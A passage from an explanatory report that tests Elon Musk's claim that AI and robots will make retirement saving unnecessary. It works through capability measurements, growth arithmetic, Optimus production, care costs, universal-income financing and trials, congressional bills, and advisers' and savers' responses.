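METR's best-known measure shows how far existing tests are from this yardstick. Its staff time human experts on software tasks, then work out an AI's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In another METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and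 colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A sixteen-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take one person two working days. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. METR's test tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge picked up over months, and results that a computer can't grade.

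Musk sometimes seems to measure intelligence by electric power. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk said in his February interview with Patel that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and compared the two in petawatts. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains use about 164 gigawatts. Musk also predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI computers into space each year. If a watt of computing counted as much as a watt of brain, one year of such launches would exceed the sum of human intelligence by this measure. But the measure doesn't show whether machines could do practical work such as helping an 85-year-old out of bed.

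### Growth and business use

Musk forecast in March that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years, which would require growth of about 26% a year. The US economy grew 2.8% in 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025, and the world economy grew a little over 3% in both years. US output per hour of work has grown by roughly 2% to 3% a year recently, up from a little over 1% in the 2010s, but AI is only one possible cause of that increase.

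| Growth rate | Where it comes from | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Roughly the recent US rate | 116 |
| 3% a year | Roughly the recent world rate | 78 |
| 4% a year | Musk's forecast for the US in 2027 | 59 |
| 26% a year | Musk's ten-year forecast | 10 |

In September 2026, the Taiwanese financial site cnyes reported that Musk expected US growth to double to 4% in 2027. That would be excellent by recent standards, but it would leave his ten-year forecast further behind schedule. If the economy grows 2% in 2026 and 4% in 2027, it will have to grow 32% a year for the next eight years to reach ten times its original size.

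Slow adoption explains part of the gap between what AI can do and what it has done for the economy. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In *The state of AI in 2026*, which the consulting firm McKinsey published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, and that share had not risen.

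There is also a reason to expect little growth at first even if Musk is right. Suppose machines take over a share *a* of all work at no cost, the people who did it move to the remaining work, and everyone keeps buying goods in the same proportions. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (1 − a)

Automating 10% of work raises output by only 11%. Automating half of it doubles output, and a tenfold increase requires machines to do 90%. Most of the gain comes when automation is nearly complete, because tasks that still need people limit total output, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Weak growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence against rapid growth in the 2030s. But growth that rapid would also depend heavily on automating the physical work in hospitals, kitchens and building sites.

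### Tesla's robots

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started producing Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, in space it had used to build the Model S and Model X. The company said these were its first humanoid robots of production quality. It designed the line to make one million robots a year and is building another in Texas with a long-term goal of 10 million, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

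Tesla has not said how many Optimus robots it has made. Its third-quarter report gives no figures for the robot's output, orders or revenue, and the entry for production capacity is blank. Musk still gave no number at the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

Tesla's Optimus production line is a long way from full speed. Musk told investors in October that it would take at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, about the million a year that Tesla designed the line for. He doesn't expect to deliver robots to other companies until around the end of 2027. He said production depends on some "10,000 things that have to go right" and will move as fast as the slowest of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*).

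The robots also have much to learn. Tesla's cars send back data that improve their driving software, but there is no comparable fleet of humanoids. Musk therefore wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that would watch people do tasks and then practise them, at what he calls an Optimus Academy. At full speed the factory could make that many in a week, but for now they would be a large part of its output and would not be available to customers while they trained.

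Some roboticists think the human shape is a mistake. RJ Scaringe, a competitor of Musk's who runs the electric carmaker Rivian and chairs a company that makes factory robots, says every additional joint needs its own motor and gearbox, and a robot on a flat factory floor doesn't need legs. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the same difficulty in 1988, when he observed that computers can match adults in intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at walking and grasping, according to KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a reprinted CNN article. Musk agrees that the hand is very hard to build, because it has to be tough enough to last for years and soft enough to pick up delicate things.

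Moravec's observation fits the events of 2026 well, since AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that Tesla's engineers were still working on a durable hand. The objection about legs is weaker for retirement than for factories, because a robot that helps an old person at home will have to cope with stairs and a house designed for people.

### Thirty million robots by 2036

Musk told Ron Baron that 20 to 30 million robots, each as productive as five people, could match the whole US workforce. About 160 million people have jobs in the United States, so matching them at that rate would take 32 million robots, slightly more than the top of his range.

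A robot could produce five times as much as a person almost entirely by working longer hours. A week has 168 hours and the average US job takes about 34, so a robot that worked nonstop at an ordinary human pace would do the work of 4.9 people. But it would have to be as good as a person and never need charging or repair. A robot that worked at half a person's speed and was out of service a fifth of the time would replace only two workers, and the country would need about 80 million of them to replace its whole workforce.

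Even 32 million robots that met Musk's standard would not bring abundance. They would roughly double the amount of work done if people kept their jobs, or keep output near today's level if everyone stopped working. An economy ten times as large as today's would need about 300 million robots, assuming output rises in line with work.

| Goal for the end of 2036 | Robots | Average built each year, 2028–2036 | Compared with Tesla's current vehicle output |
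|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Musk's range | 20 million | 2.2 million | 1.2 times |
| Match everyone now working in the US | 32 million | 3.6 million | 1.9 times |
| Tenfold US economy | 300 million | 33 million | 18 times |
| Musk's world forecast | 1 billion | 111 million | 60 times |

The last column uses the 464,391 vehicles that Tesla (2026) reported building in the third quarter, a rate of about 1.86 million a year. The averages leave out replacements for worn-out robots. If robots working around the clock last five years, keeping 32 million of them running would take 6.4 million new ones a year.

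A fleet of 32 million by 2036 is ambitious but possible. If all manufacturers together built a million robots in 2029 and then raised output by 50% a year, they would have built 49 million by the end of 2036. World sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, grew at about that rate between 2019 and 2024, from roughly 2 million to 17 million a year. Barclays expects a market of $200 billion for humanoid robots by 2035, according to KSL. If that means yearly sales, and a robot costs $20,000, a price Musk has aimed for, buyers would purchase 10 million robots in 2035, close to the 11 million built that year in the example above.

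The forecast of a billion robots within ten years is much harder to defend. Starting from the same million in 2029, manufacturers would have to multiply their output by two and a half every year for seven years. Musk thinks there may be 10 billion in 15 years and 100 billion in 20, according to *馬斯克：20年後可能有1,000億台人形機器人* (鍾, 2026).

A billion robots would still be too few to produce the tenfold increase in the economy that Musk predicts over the same ten years, if he means the world economy. About 3.6 billion people work worldwide, and a billion robots would add the work of five billion more. That would make the world economy about 2.4 times its present size, or about three times with the 30% that Musk expects superintelligent software to add. By his own figures, there would not be enough robots for a tenfold increase until some time between 2036 and 2041.

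### What older people pay for

Most goods that have become much cheaper are a small part of a retiree's budget. The US price index for televisions has fallen by more than 95% since 2000, although much of that drop is an adjustment for better screens rather than a fall in sticker prices. The price of using AI has fallen even faster. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input to GPT-4. By July 2024 it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which scored nearly as well on a common test of knowledge.

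The main costs of old age have moved the other way.

| Cost | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Medicare premium, per month | $174.70 (2024) | $202.90 (2026) | +16% |
| Private nursing home room, per year | $116,800 (2023) | $127,750 (2024) | +9% |
| Assisted living, per year | $64,200 (2023) | $70,800 (2024) | +10% |

Social Security benefits rose by only 5.4% over the two years measured for the Medicare premium. The figures for care are national medians from the yearly survey by the insurer Genworth and its subsidiary CareScout. A year in a private nursing home room costs about five times the average annual Social Security benefit. House prices rose by roughly half between early 2020 and 2025, about twice as much as consumer prices. That made many older homeowners richer but hurt people who still had to buy.

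Care is expensive mainly because it takes many hours of human work. When workers in other industries become more productive and earn more, care homes have to raise wages too or lose their staff, even if looking after a resident takes as long as before. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Progress in software alone can therefore make care more expensive compared with other goods and services.

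It also means that a capable robot would save families a lot of money. The same survey put the median cost of a home health aide in 2024 at $77,792 a year for 44 hours a week. A $20,000 robot that lasted five years would cost $4,000 a year, plus power and repairs. Even if it could safely do only half of the aide's work, it would save a family more than $30,000 a year. Recent prices show that households have seen none of this saving so far. Nobody has such a robot to sell yet, so those prices can't show whether one is coming.

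### Musk's dated predictions

Musk has made many forecasts with deadlines. The eight below are well-known ones about AI, self-driving and robots. They are not a random sample, and people tend to remember spectacular misses better than modest successes.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed; an owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast trip without interventions in December 2025 |
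| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; a small service began in Austin in June 2025 |
| August 2021 | Prototype of a humanoid robot | 2022 | On time |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed, if it means all mental tasks |
| July 2024 | Useful Optimus robots in low production for Tesla, then high production for other companies | 2025, then 2026 | Late; first production-quality robots in 2026, outside deliveries expected around the end of 2027 |
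| June 2025 | Digital superintelligence could arrive | 2025 or 2026 | Not yet |
| February 2026 | AI can do anything a person can do with a computer | End of 2026 | Not yet |
| March 2026 | Optimus in high volume | Around summer 2027 | Not yet due; now expected in late 2027 |

The robotaxi forecast shows how Musk can be right about the direction and badly wrong about the date. Tesla began carrying passengers in its Cybercab, a car designed to drive itself, in Austin on 3 September 2026. By the end of that month, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver, nine-tenths of it in the latest quarter, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. That is about as far as 150 American drivers travel in a year. Separately, 1.74 million Tesla owners subscribe to a version of the self-driving software that they have to supervise.

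His record in manufacturing is better. In July 2017 he expected Tesla to be building 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it reached that rate six months late. In 2016 he planned to build 500,000 cars a year by 2018, which Tesla did in 2020. Both targets took about twice as long as he forecast, whereas the coast-to-coast drive took about eight times as long. But in 2020 he said Tesla would probably build 20 million vehicles a year before 2030, and it now builds fewer than a tenth of that number.

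Musk has also pushed back the date for his main yardstick, AI that is smarter than all humans combined. In March 2024 he wrote that this would probably happen by 2029. In July 2026 he thought it was about five years away, or around 2031.

When Musk's timelines are wrong, they are usually too early, so a saver can allow for the error. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in writing that if Musk gives a timeline, "it means nothing". If abundance takes twice as long as Musk said in July 2026, it will arrive in 2046 instead of 2036. Someone who is 30 in 2026 would then be 50 and might still have saved too much, while someone who is 60 in 2026 and stops work at 67 would already have paid for 13 years of retirement.

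A rule like that can't predict whether a forecast will come true at all. The coast-to-coast drive looked like a failure in 2024, but by 2026 it looked like a success that came eight years late. Tesla may also reach the forecast 20 million vehicles late, or it may never build that many. AI that speeds up research might shorten the delays that were normal in the past, though the new date for Optimus does not suggest that it has done so yet.

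Musk's record with cars and robots is also no guide to how governments and owners would share the proceeds.

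## Universal high income as a policy: costs, trials and commitments

People without wages or capital could stop saving only if someone paid them an income, and nobody has promised to. As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress, federal budget or agency plan appears to provide for a universal high income in the United States. Governments and researchers have paid people much smaller amounts, and several politicians and AI companies have proposed such payments.

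### What $100,000 a year would cost

Musk has never named a figure. As an illustration, paying $100,000 a year to each of the roughly 340 million US residents, children included, would cost about $34 trillion a year.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the federal government collected $5.2 trillion and ran a deficit of $1.8 trillion, or 5.9% of the economy, according to American Action Forum's *CBO*. That puts the size of the economy at about $30.5 trillion. Revenue grew only 3% in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

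| Size of the economy | Yearly output | Federal revenue at today's 17% of output | Cost of the payments, as a share of output | Cost compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $30.5 trillion | $5.2 trillion | 111% | 6.5 times |
| Doubled | $61 trillion | $10.4 trillion | 56% | 3.3 times |
| Ten times | $305 trillion | $52 trillion | 11% | 0.65 times |

The government could not pay everyone $100,000 a year today, however it raised the money, because the payments would exceed the country's entire output. Households consume only about two-thirds of that output, or roughly $60,000 per person. If everyone tried to spend $100,000, prices would rise until the money bought no more than the economy could supply.

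If the economy doubled, the payments would be possible but very hard to finance. Together with the $7 trillion the government already spends, they would take 67% of output. Denmark and France, which have some of the highest taxes in the rich world, collect about 45%.

That comparison overstates the burden, because taxpayers would receive the payment too. In the doubled economy, someone with an average income of about $179,000 would pay $100,000 towards the scheme and get $100,000 back. But the scheme would take 56 cents of every extra dollar anyone earned, on top of the taxes needed for other government spending. That would discourage work and investment while the economy still needed both.

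In an economy ten times as large, the payments and all of today's federal spending would together take about 13% of output, a smaller share than the government collects now. Even if other federal spending grew as fast as the economy, the total would be about 34%. Musk's scheme is therefore affordable if his growth forecast is right. At 3% growth a year, though, the economy would only double by about 2050.

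Making retirement saving unnecessary would cost far less than a universal high income. The worker in the earlier example, who earns $60,000, needs about $34,900 a year on top of Social Security to keep the same standard of living in retirement. Paying that to the roughly 62 million Americans aged 65 or over would cost about $2.2 trillion a year, or 7% of today's output. Congress could fund this without superintelligence, but it would have to raise federal revenue by about two-fifths, which is politically unlikely.

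### Taxes, new money and shares

A government could pay for such an income through taxes, by issuing money, or by giving people shares in companies.

Taxes are the most familiar way to fund a universal high income, but most current taxes depend on wages. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in about five-sixths of federal revenue. If machines replaced most paid work, that revenue would shrink just as the payments came due, and Congress would have to tax profits, property or the use of AI instead. Owners could move their capital abroad in response.

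Taxing the very rich would not fund a universal high income at today's level of wealth. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna proposed a 5% annual tax on the wealth of the country's 938 billionaires, who own a total of $8.2 trillion, according to *Sanders and Khanna Introduce Legislation to Tax Billionaire Wealth*. The tax would raise about $410 billion in its first year, or $1,200 per resident. Even if the government could seize the entire $8.2 trillion and sell it at full value, the money would give every resident an income of $100,000 a year for less than three months.

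Borrowing would also do little to pay for a universal high income. The federal deficit reached $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026 and the national debt passed $40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

Musk prefers federal cheques funded by issuing money. If the economy grows 3% a year and people keep spending money at the recent rate, the government can issue at most about $650 billion a year, or $1,900 per person, without raising prices. Consumer prices were already rising at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so even that much would have been risky.

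The closest precedent is the pandemic, which Musk has cited. Congress approved the first cheques in March 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, and the government sent most adults up to $3,200 each in three rounds. This showed that it can pay nearly everyone quickly, but economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco later estimated that US pandemic support as a whole may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021.

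Shares would give people a claim on profits from AI without a new tax every year. In June 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes an initial 5% annual dividend, or about $1,030 per person a year. To pay everyone $100,000 a year at the same rate, a fund would need $680 trillion, nearly 100 times as much.

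The fund would grow with the value of AI companies, so it would pay more in the future Musk expects. If their value rose tenfold, each person would get about $10,300. Sanders says that if their value fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The federal budget would not bear them, but the public would own half the stock and so would receive smaller dividends.

### A SpaceX share for every child

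Musk has also begun to favour giving shares directly to the public. In October 2026 he wrote on X that this was the right approach and called the shares "stakes in the future economy", according to Lin (2026) in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*.

On 19 October Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in America. The gift was worth about $10.8 billion, or roughly 1% of his holdings in the company, according to *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026). InternetUA reports that journalists linked the promise to Anthropic's announcement that it would put a large part of its stock into a charitable fund.

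On 25 November Musk doubled the offer to two SpaceX shares per child, one from the company and one from him. At that day's closing price of $127.44, Lin put the gift at about $255 per child, or nearly $18 billion if all of the nearly 70 million Trump accounts qualify. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, reached $18.35 billion by counting all 72 million minors. The share price had fallen about 13% since the October promise.

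Other shareholders will bear part of the cost. SpaceX will create new shares for its half, which will reduce every existing owner's stake by about 0.5%. Musk owns about 45% of the company, so he will bear a little under half of that loss, and he will also give the matching shares from his own holdings.

Musk said SpaceX would transfer its shares in December and that he would add his own in June 2027, when he is free to transfer them. SpaceX's donation will go to accounts that are "currently active", but the company has not explained whether that includes the many accounts that parents have yet to claim. Families generally cannot sell donated stock for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first.

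The day after doubling the gift, Musk wrote that he would donate another share to every child every year. He could afford that for a long time, but a child who received one share a year for 18 years would have stock worth about $2,300 at the November price. Giving every adult and child an income of $100,000 a year would take about 785 shares per person annually.

### What the cash trials found

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI head Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the best-known US trial of regular cash payments. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household income averaged about $30,000 a year. From late 2020, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month.

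*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Not counting the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's. They spent most of the extra time on leisure.

In a companion paper, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that recipients spent at least $300 more a month, chiefly on housing, food and cars. They had more assets but also more debt, so their net worth hardly changed, and the average recipient was no closer to being able to retire after receiving $36,000.

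A smaller German trial, which reported in April 2025, had a different result. The association Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years. They were also aged 21 to 40, but they lived alone and most had steady jobs. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as the control group did, and saved a large part of the money. Better-off people can evidently save a temporary payment more easily than people who are short of money for rent and car repairs.

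In 2025 results from the US trial Baby's First Years, children of 400 low-income mothers who received $333 a month showed no clear difference in development at age four from children of 600 who received $20. But *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) found that one-off payments of about $1,000 to poor households in rural Kenya cut infant deaths by nearly half. The same amount of money does far more for families who can't otherwise reach a clinic.

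One of the longest trials is also in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years. It gave people in other villages either the same monthly payment for two years or a single lump sum. Two years in, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) found no overall drop in work in any group. Many people in the 12-year group put part of the money into savings clubs, where members pool contributions and take turns receiving a lump sum.

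### Why these trials cannot test Musk's idea

In all of these trials, the payments were too small or ended too soon to replace a lifetime's earnings, and the recipients knew it. Someone who expects payments to stop after three years has good reason to keep a job and save. The researchers therefore could not find out whether people would stop preparing for old age if they received a high income for life.

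The recipients were also a tiny part of the economy. A landlord in Dallas does not raise rents across a neighbourhood because a few tenants have an extra $1,000 a month, but might if everyone had it. Everyone else was still working and producing the goods that recipients bought. Donors and foundations supplied the money, so the trials did not test whether voters would accept the taxes.

For the same reason, a trial that went badly would not refute Musk's claim. Critics of basic income point to the drop in work in the OpenResearch study as a drawback, but people working 1.3 hours less a week would hardly matter if robots did nearly all the work.

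Lottery winners give a better idea of how people respond to a large income. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed winners of a Massachusetts lottery that paid its prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years. For each extra dollar of yearly prize money, winners earned about 11 cents less from work, and those aged 55 to 65 cut back the most. Winners still saved about 16% of the prize money, although they too knew when the payments would end.

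### Alaska's dividend and the value of a promise

Alaska has come closest to a permanent universal income in the United States. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend. The amount was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. It found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that residents spend the dividend at local businesses, which then hire more people. A trial that pays a few hundred scattered people could not detect this effect on hiring.

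The fund holds more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 per resident, but one person's 2025 dividend would cover only about three days in a private nursing home room at the national median price. The state now uses much of the fund's earnings to pay for public services.

A government can easily cut a payment that people have come to count on, as Alaska's did in 2016. Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend during a budget crisis, and residents received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depends on a yearly decision by the legislature, regardless of the formula in state law.

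Social Security is hard to cut because so many voters depend on it, but workers have no contractual right to their future benefits. The US Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that Congress can change them. Congress could also change a universal high income created by an ordinary law. Someone who stopped saving at 30 would be relying on about twenty future Congresses to maintain that income until they reached retirement age, and on more after that.

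### Bessent, the Senate and Khosla

Treasury secretary Scott Bessent is the most senior US official to endorse Musk's claim. On 27 July 2026, Fox News host Sean Hannity asked him whether he shared Musk's belief that AI will make people too rich to need retirement savings. Bessent said he did, "but I think I would change the timeline", according to Raw Story's *Bessent says Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026). He called Musk "normally early" but gave no date of his own.

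Bessent therefore agreed with the conclusion but made it less useful to anyone now deciding whether to save. He also said that a quarter of the jobs in 2026 did not exist in 2000. Like Musk's example of the bank clerks, this suggests that people will find new work and still need to save.

His endorsement seems at odds with his official duties. A month earlier he had promoted Trump accounts as "a game changer" (Fortune, 2026). As Treasury secretary, he is also the managing trustee of Social Security, whose trustees expect the retirement fund to run short in 2032. Raw Story's account of the interview includes no plan from him to replace savings or benefits with a high income.

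Later that week a reporter could not find any senator who shared Musk's view, according to Raw Story's *'Delusional': Elon Musk's latest vow bashed as pie in the sky* (2026). Pete Ricketts, a wealthy Nebraska Republican, advised Americans to keep planning for retirement with their retirement accounts. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he would be satisfied if AI "didn't take all the jobs". Altman, who was at the Capitol to meet senators, also disagreed with Musk. The article quotes only a few senators, but a universal high income would need majority support in the Senate.

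Vinod Khosla agrees with Musk about the technology and has thought more about this political obstacle. His condition that politics must permit the abundance comes from a 2024 essay. In it, he argues that AI replaces human brainpower, whereas earlier inventions such as the microprocessor added to it. According to Lichtenberg, he writes that the result will depend on elected officials' "willingness to tackle the severe redistribution problem". He does not predict that they will. He has also forecast five years of rising productivity and cost cutting before a decade of falling prices. On that schedule, many people would lose their wages before they saw much benefit from cheaper goods.

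### What Congress has proposed

Lawmakers introduced several bills in 2026 that respond to AI or to the wealth of its owners, but none would provide a high income.

| Month | Main sponsors | What people would get | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sanders and Khanna | $3,000 each in the first year, for households making $150,000 or less | 5% yearly tax on billionaires' wealth |
| June | Sanders | More than $1,000 a year each | Half the stock of the largest AI companies |
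| August | Greg Casar | Jobs in building and care, if AI causes mass unemployment | Tax on AI tokens |
| September | Mark Kelly | A trust fund for workers and jobseekers | Companies that benefit most from AI |
| October | Ron Wyden | Up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefit when joblessness reaches 8.5% | Not reported |

The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) calls the June proposal the first federal bill to give the public a stake in AI. The bill would do little to reduce the need for retirement saving. In a simple model of a saver who wants a steady standard of living, receiving $1,000 a year at every age does not reduce the saving needed, because it raises income equally before and after retirement. A universal payment removes the need to save only when wages have become small compared with it.

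The later bills mainly concern people of working age. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents the Texas Democrat's bill as protection against mass unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the money would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The elder care could save retirees money, though that is not the bill's main purpose. Kelly's fund would support workers and communities as the economy changes, according to Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Wyden's bill would double the usual 26-week maximum for unemployment benefits, as Blake (2026) explains in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Many other proposals would fund training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount,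 lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Some AI companies want to go further than most lawmakers. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. President Trump has said there is "something very interesting" about the public holding a stake in AI companies, Newsday reports, and California Governor Gavin Newsom has told officials to study a similar idea, according to Gizmodo. These proposals and comments suggest that the subject has become respectable, but none of them provides retirees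 with an income.

### Whether Musk means it

*Elon Musk's Universal Income Advocacy Can't Be Taken Seriously* (Carter, 2026), a furious blog polemic, argues that Musk's support for a universal income is in bad faith. It cites his politics, including his hostility to migrants and his part in cutting federal programmes in 2025, as evidence that he does not mean "universal" to include everyone. Carter can't know Musk's motives, but it is fair to compare Musk's promise of plenty for all with his record on public spending on the poor.

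Musk's criticism of Social Security, the nearest thing the United States has to a universal income for the old, raises a similar doubt. In February 2025 he called it "the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time" on Joe Rogan's podcast, arguing that people are living longer and having fewer children while the government's obligations grow. He could reply that robots would solve this problem by making up for the shortage of young workers, but he has put more effort into criticising the programme's finances than into explaining how a much larger scheme would work.

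On the other side, Musk has held this view since at least November 2016, when he said that automation would probably lead to a universal basic income. That was more than six years before he founded his own AI company. He has also accepted large tax bills. In November 2021 he asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, which would make him pay tax on the gains, and promised to abide by the vote. They said yes, and in December he wrote that he would pay more than $11 billion in tax that year. He would have owed part of that anyway, because he held stock options that were about to expire. A few weeks before the vote, he had attacked a Democratic proposal to tax billionaires on gains they had not yet cashed in. That proposal is closer to the kind of tax a universal high income might need.

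Musk's SpaceX gift will cost him a substantial sum if he completes it in June 2027. But he couldn't pay for a universal high income, even as the richest person in the world. His $11 billion in tax came to about $32 per US resident, and giving away his whole fortune of about $917 billion would provide each resident with a one-time payment of roughly $2,700.

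## How advisers, savers and bond markets have responded

No government has committed to a universal high income, so people have to judge for themselves whether to count on one. Almost all financial advisers have told them not to. Investors in long-term US government bonds have also been accepting interest rates that make little sense if everyone is about to become rich.

### What the advisers said

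In January 2026 Business Insider asked seven personal finance and AI experts about Musk's podcast remark. They warned workers to keep planning for retirement and questioned whether households would share equally in the gains from AI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) reported the warnings again after the October post. Raw Story's *Treasury Secretary claims Americans won't need retirement savings* (2026) had already reported the planners' criticism alongside Bessent's endorsement of Musk.

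Seven experts can agree by chance. Journalists don't choose experts at random, but even a random sample of seven would include no Musk supporters about 21% of the time if one in five experts sided with him.

Other advisers gave Musk a little more credit. Conor Kelly, a partner at the advice firm Prime Capital Financial, calls himself a Musk fan but said, "It's hard to imagine money simply disappearing in our near-term future." He noted that people have always used some form of money, from shells and beads to digital payments, and thought abundance would make scarce assets such as property more valuable, according to Noude (2026) in *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner*, which draws on a Yahoo Finance column from May. If he is right, people who expect abundance have a reason to buy a house early.

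Pam Krueger, who founded a service that matches people with advisers, accepted that AI and automation were already lowering some costs. But she asked why, if she believed Musk, she shouldn't empty her 401(k) and spend it all now, and answered that she is not Elon Musk. She also said that savers would simply be better prepared if the future turned out to be cheaper, which overlooks what they gave up to save. Dan Galli, a planner in Massachusetts, said that only some of the futuristic promises of his childhood had come true in the sixty years since.

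All of these advisers have a financial interest in people continuing to save. Many charge about 1% a year of the money they manage, so a client who retires with $465,000, like the worker in the earlier example, would pay around $4,650 a year. In RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), Dean Anderson called the advice poor and a major risk for most people. He founded the New Zealand investment company Kernel Wealth. The Value Research columnist tells readers to treat his own enthusiasm for saving "with a healthy dose of suspicion".

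Critics with less of a financial stake reached the same conclusion. Olivia S. Mitchell, a professor at the Wharton business school, called the advice risky and potentially damaging to people's finances, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, rejects the idea that people could stop saving, even though she expects AI to make Americans richer and has invested in it through an index fund.

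Financial planners know a lot about what happens to people who reach 67 without savings, so their agreement is good evidence that not saving would be a costly mistake if Musk is wrong. But they have no special knowledge of when robots will be able to run a hospital, so their agreement adds very little on that question to the evidence from Tesla's production line or METR's tests.

### What Americans have saved

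Many Americans have saved too little for Musk's advice to make much difference to them. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 54% of families had a retirement account, with a median balance of $87,000. For families aged 55 to 64 with an account, the median was $185,000, or 40% of the $465,000 that the worker in the earlier example needs. Fortune reported in July 2026 that nearly four in ten Americans approaching their sixties had no retirement account.

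In the workplace retirement plans that the investment company Vanguard runs for millions of people, the median balance was $38,176 at the end of 2024. The average was $148,153 because a minority of large accounts pulled it up. Workers in these plans contributed an average of 7.7% of their pay in 2024, up from 7.4% in 2023, and employer contributions brought the total to about 12%.

Shorter-term savings are thin too. In the Federal Reserve's separate survey of household finances, 55% of adults had enough saved to cover three months' expenses, down from 59% in 2021, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security*. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College found that 83% of retirees have unexpected costs, mostly for home repairs and health, averaging about $6,000 a year, HousingWire reports. That is nearly a quarter of the average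 Social Security benefit, and only 58% had enough cash to cover one year of such costs.

These figures describe needs that exist whatever happens in 2036. They also show that if many people took Musk's advice and it proved wrong, the households hurt most would be those that have started to save but have less than $465,000. They could easily be talked out of saving and lack the cushion that wealthier households have, while households with no account have no contributions to stop.

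### Whether Musk has changed how much people save

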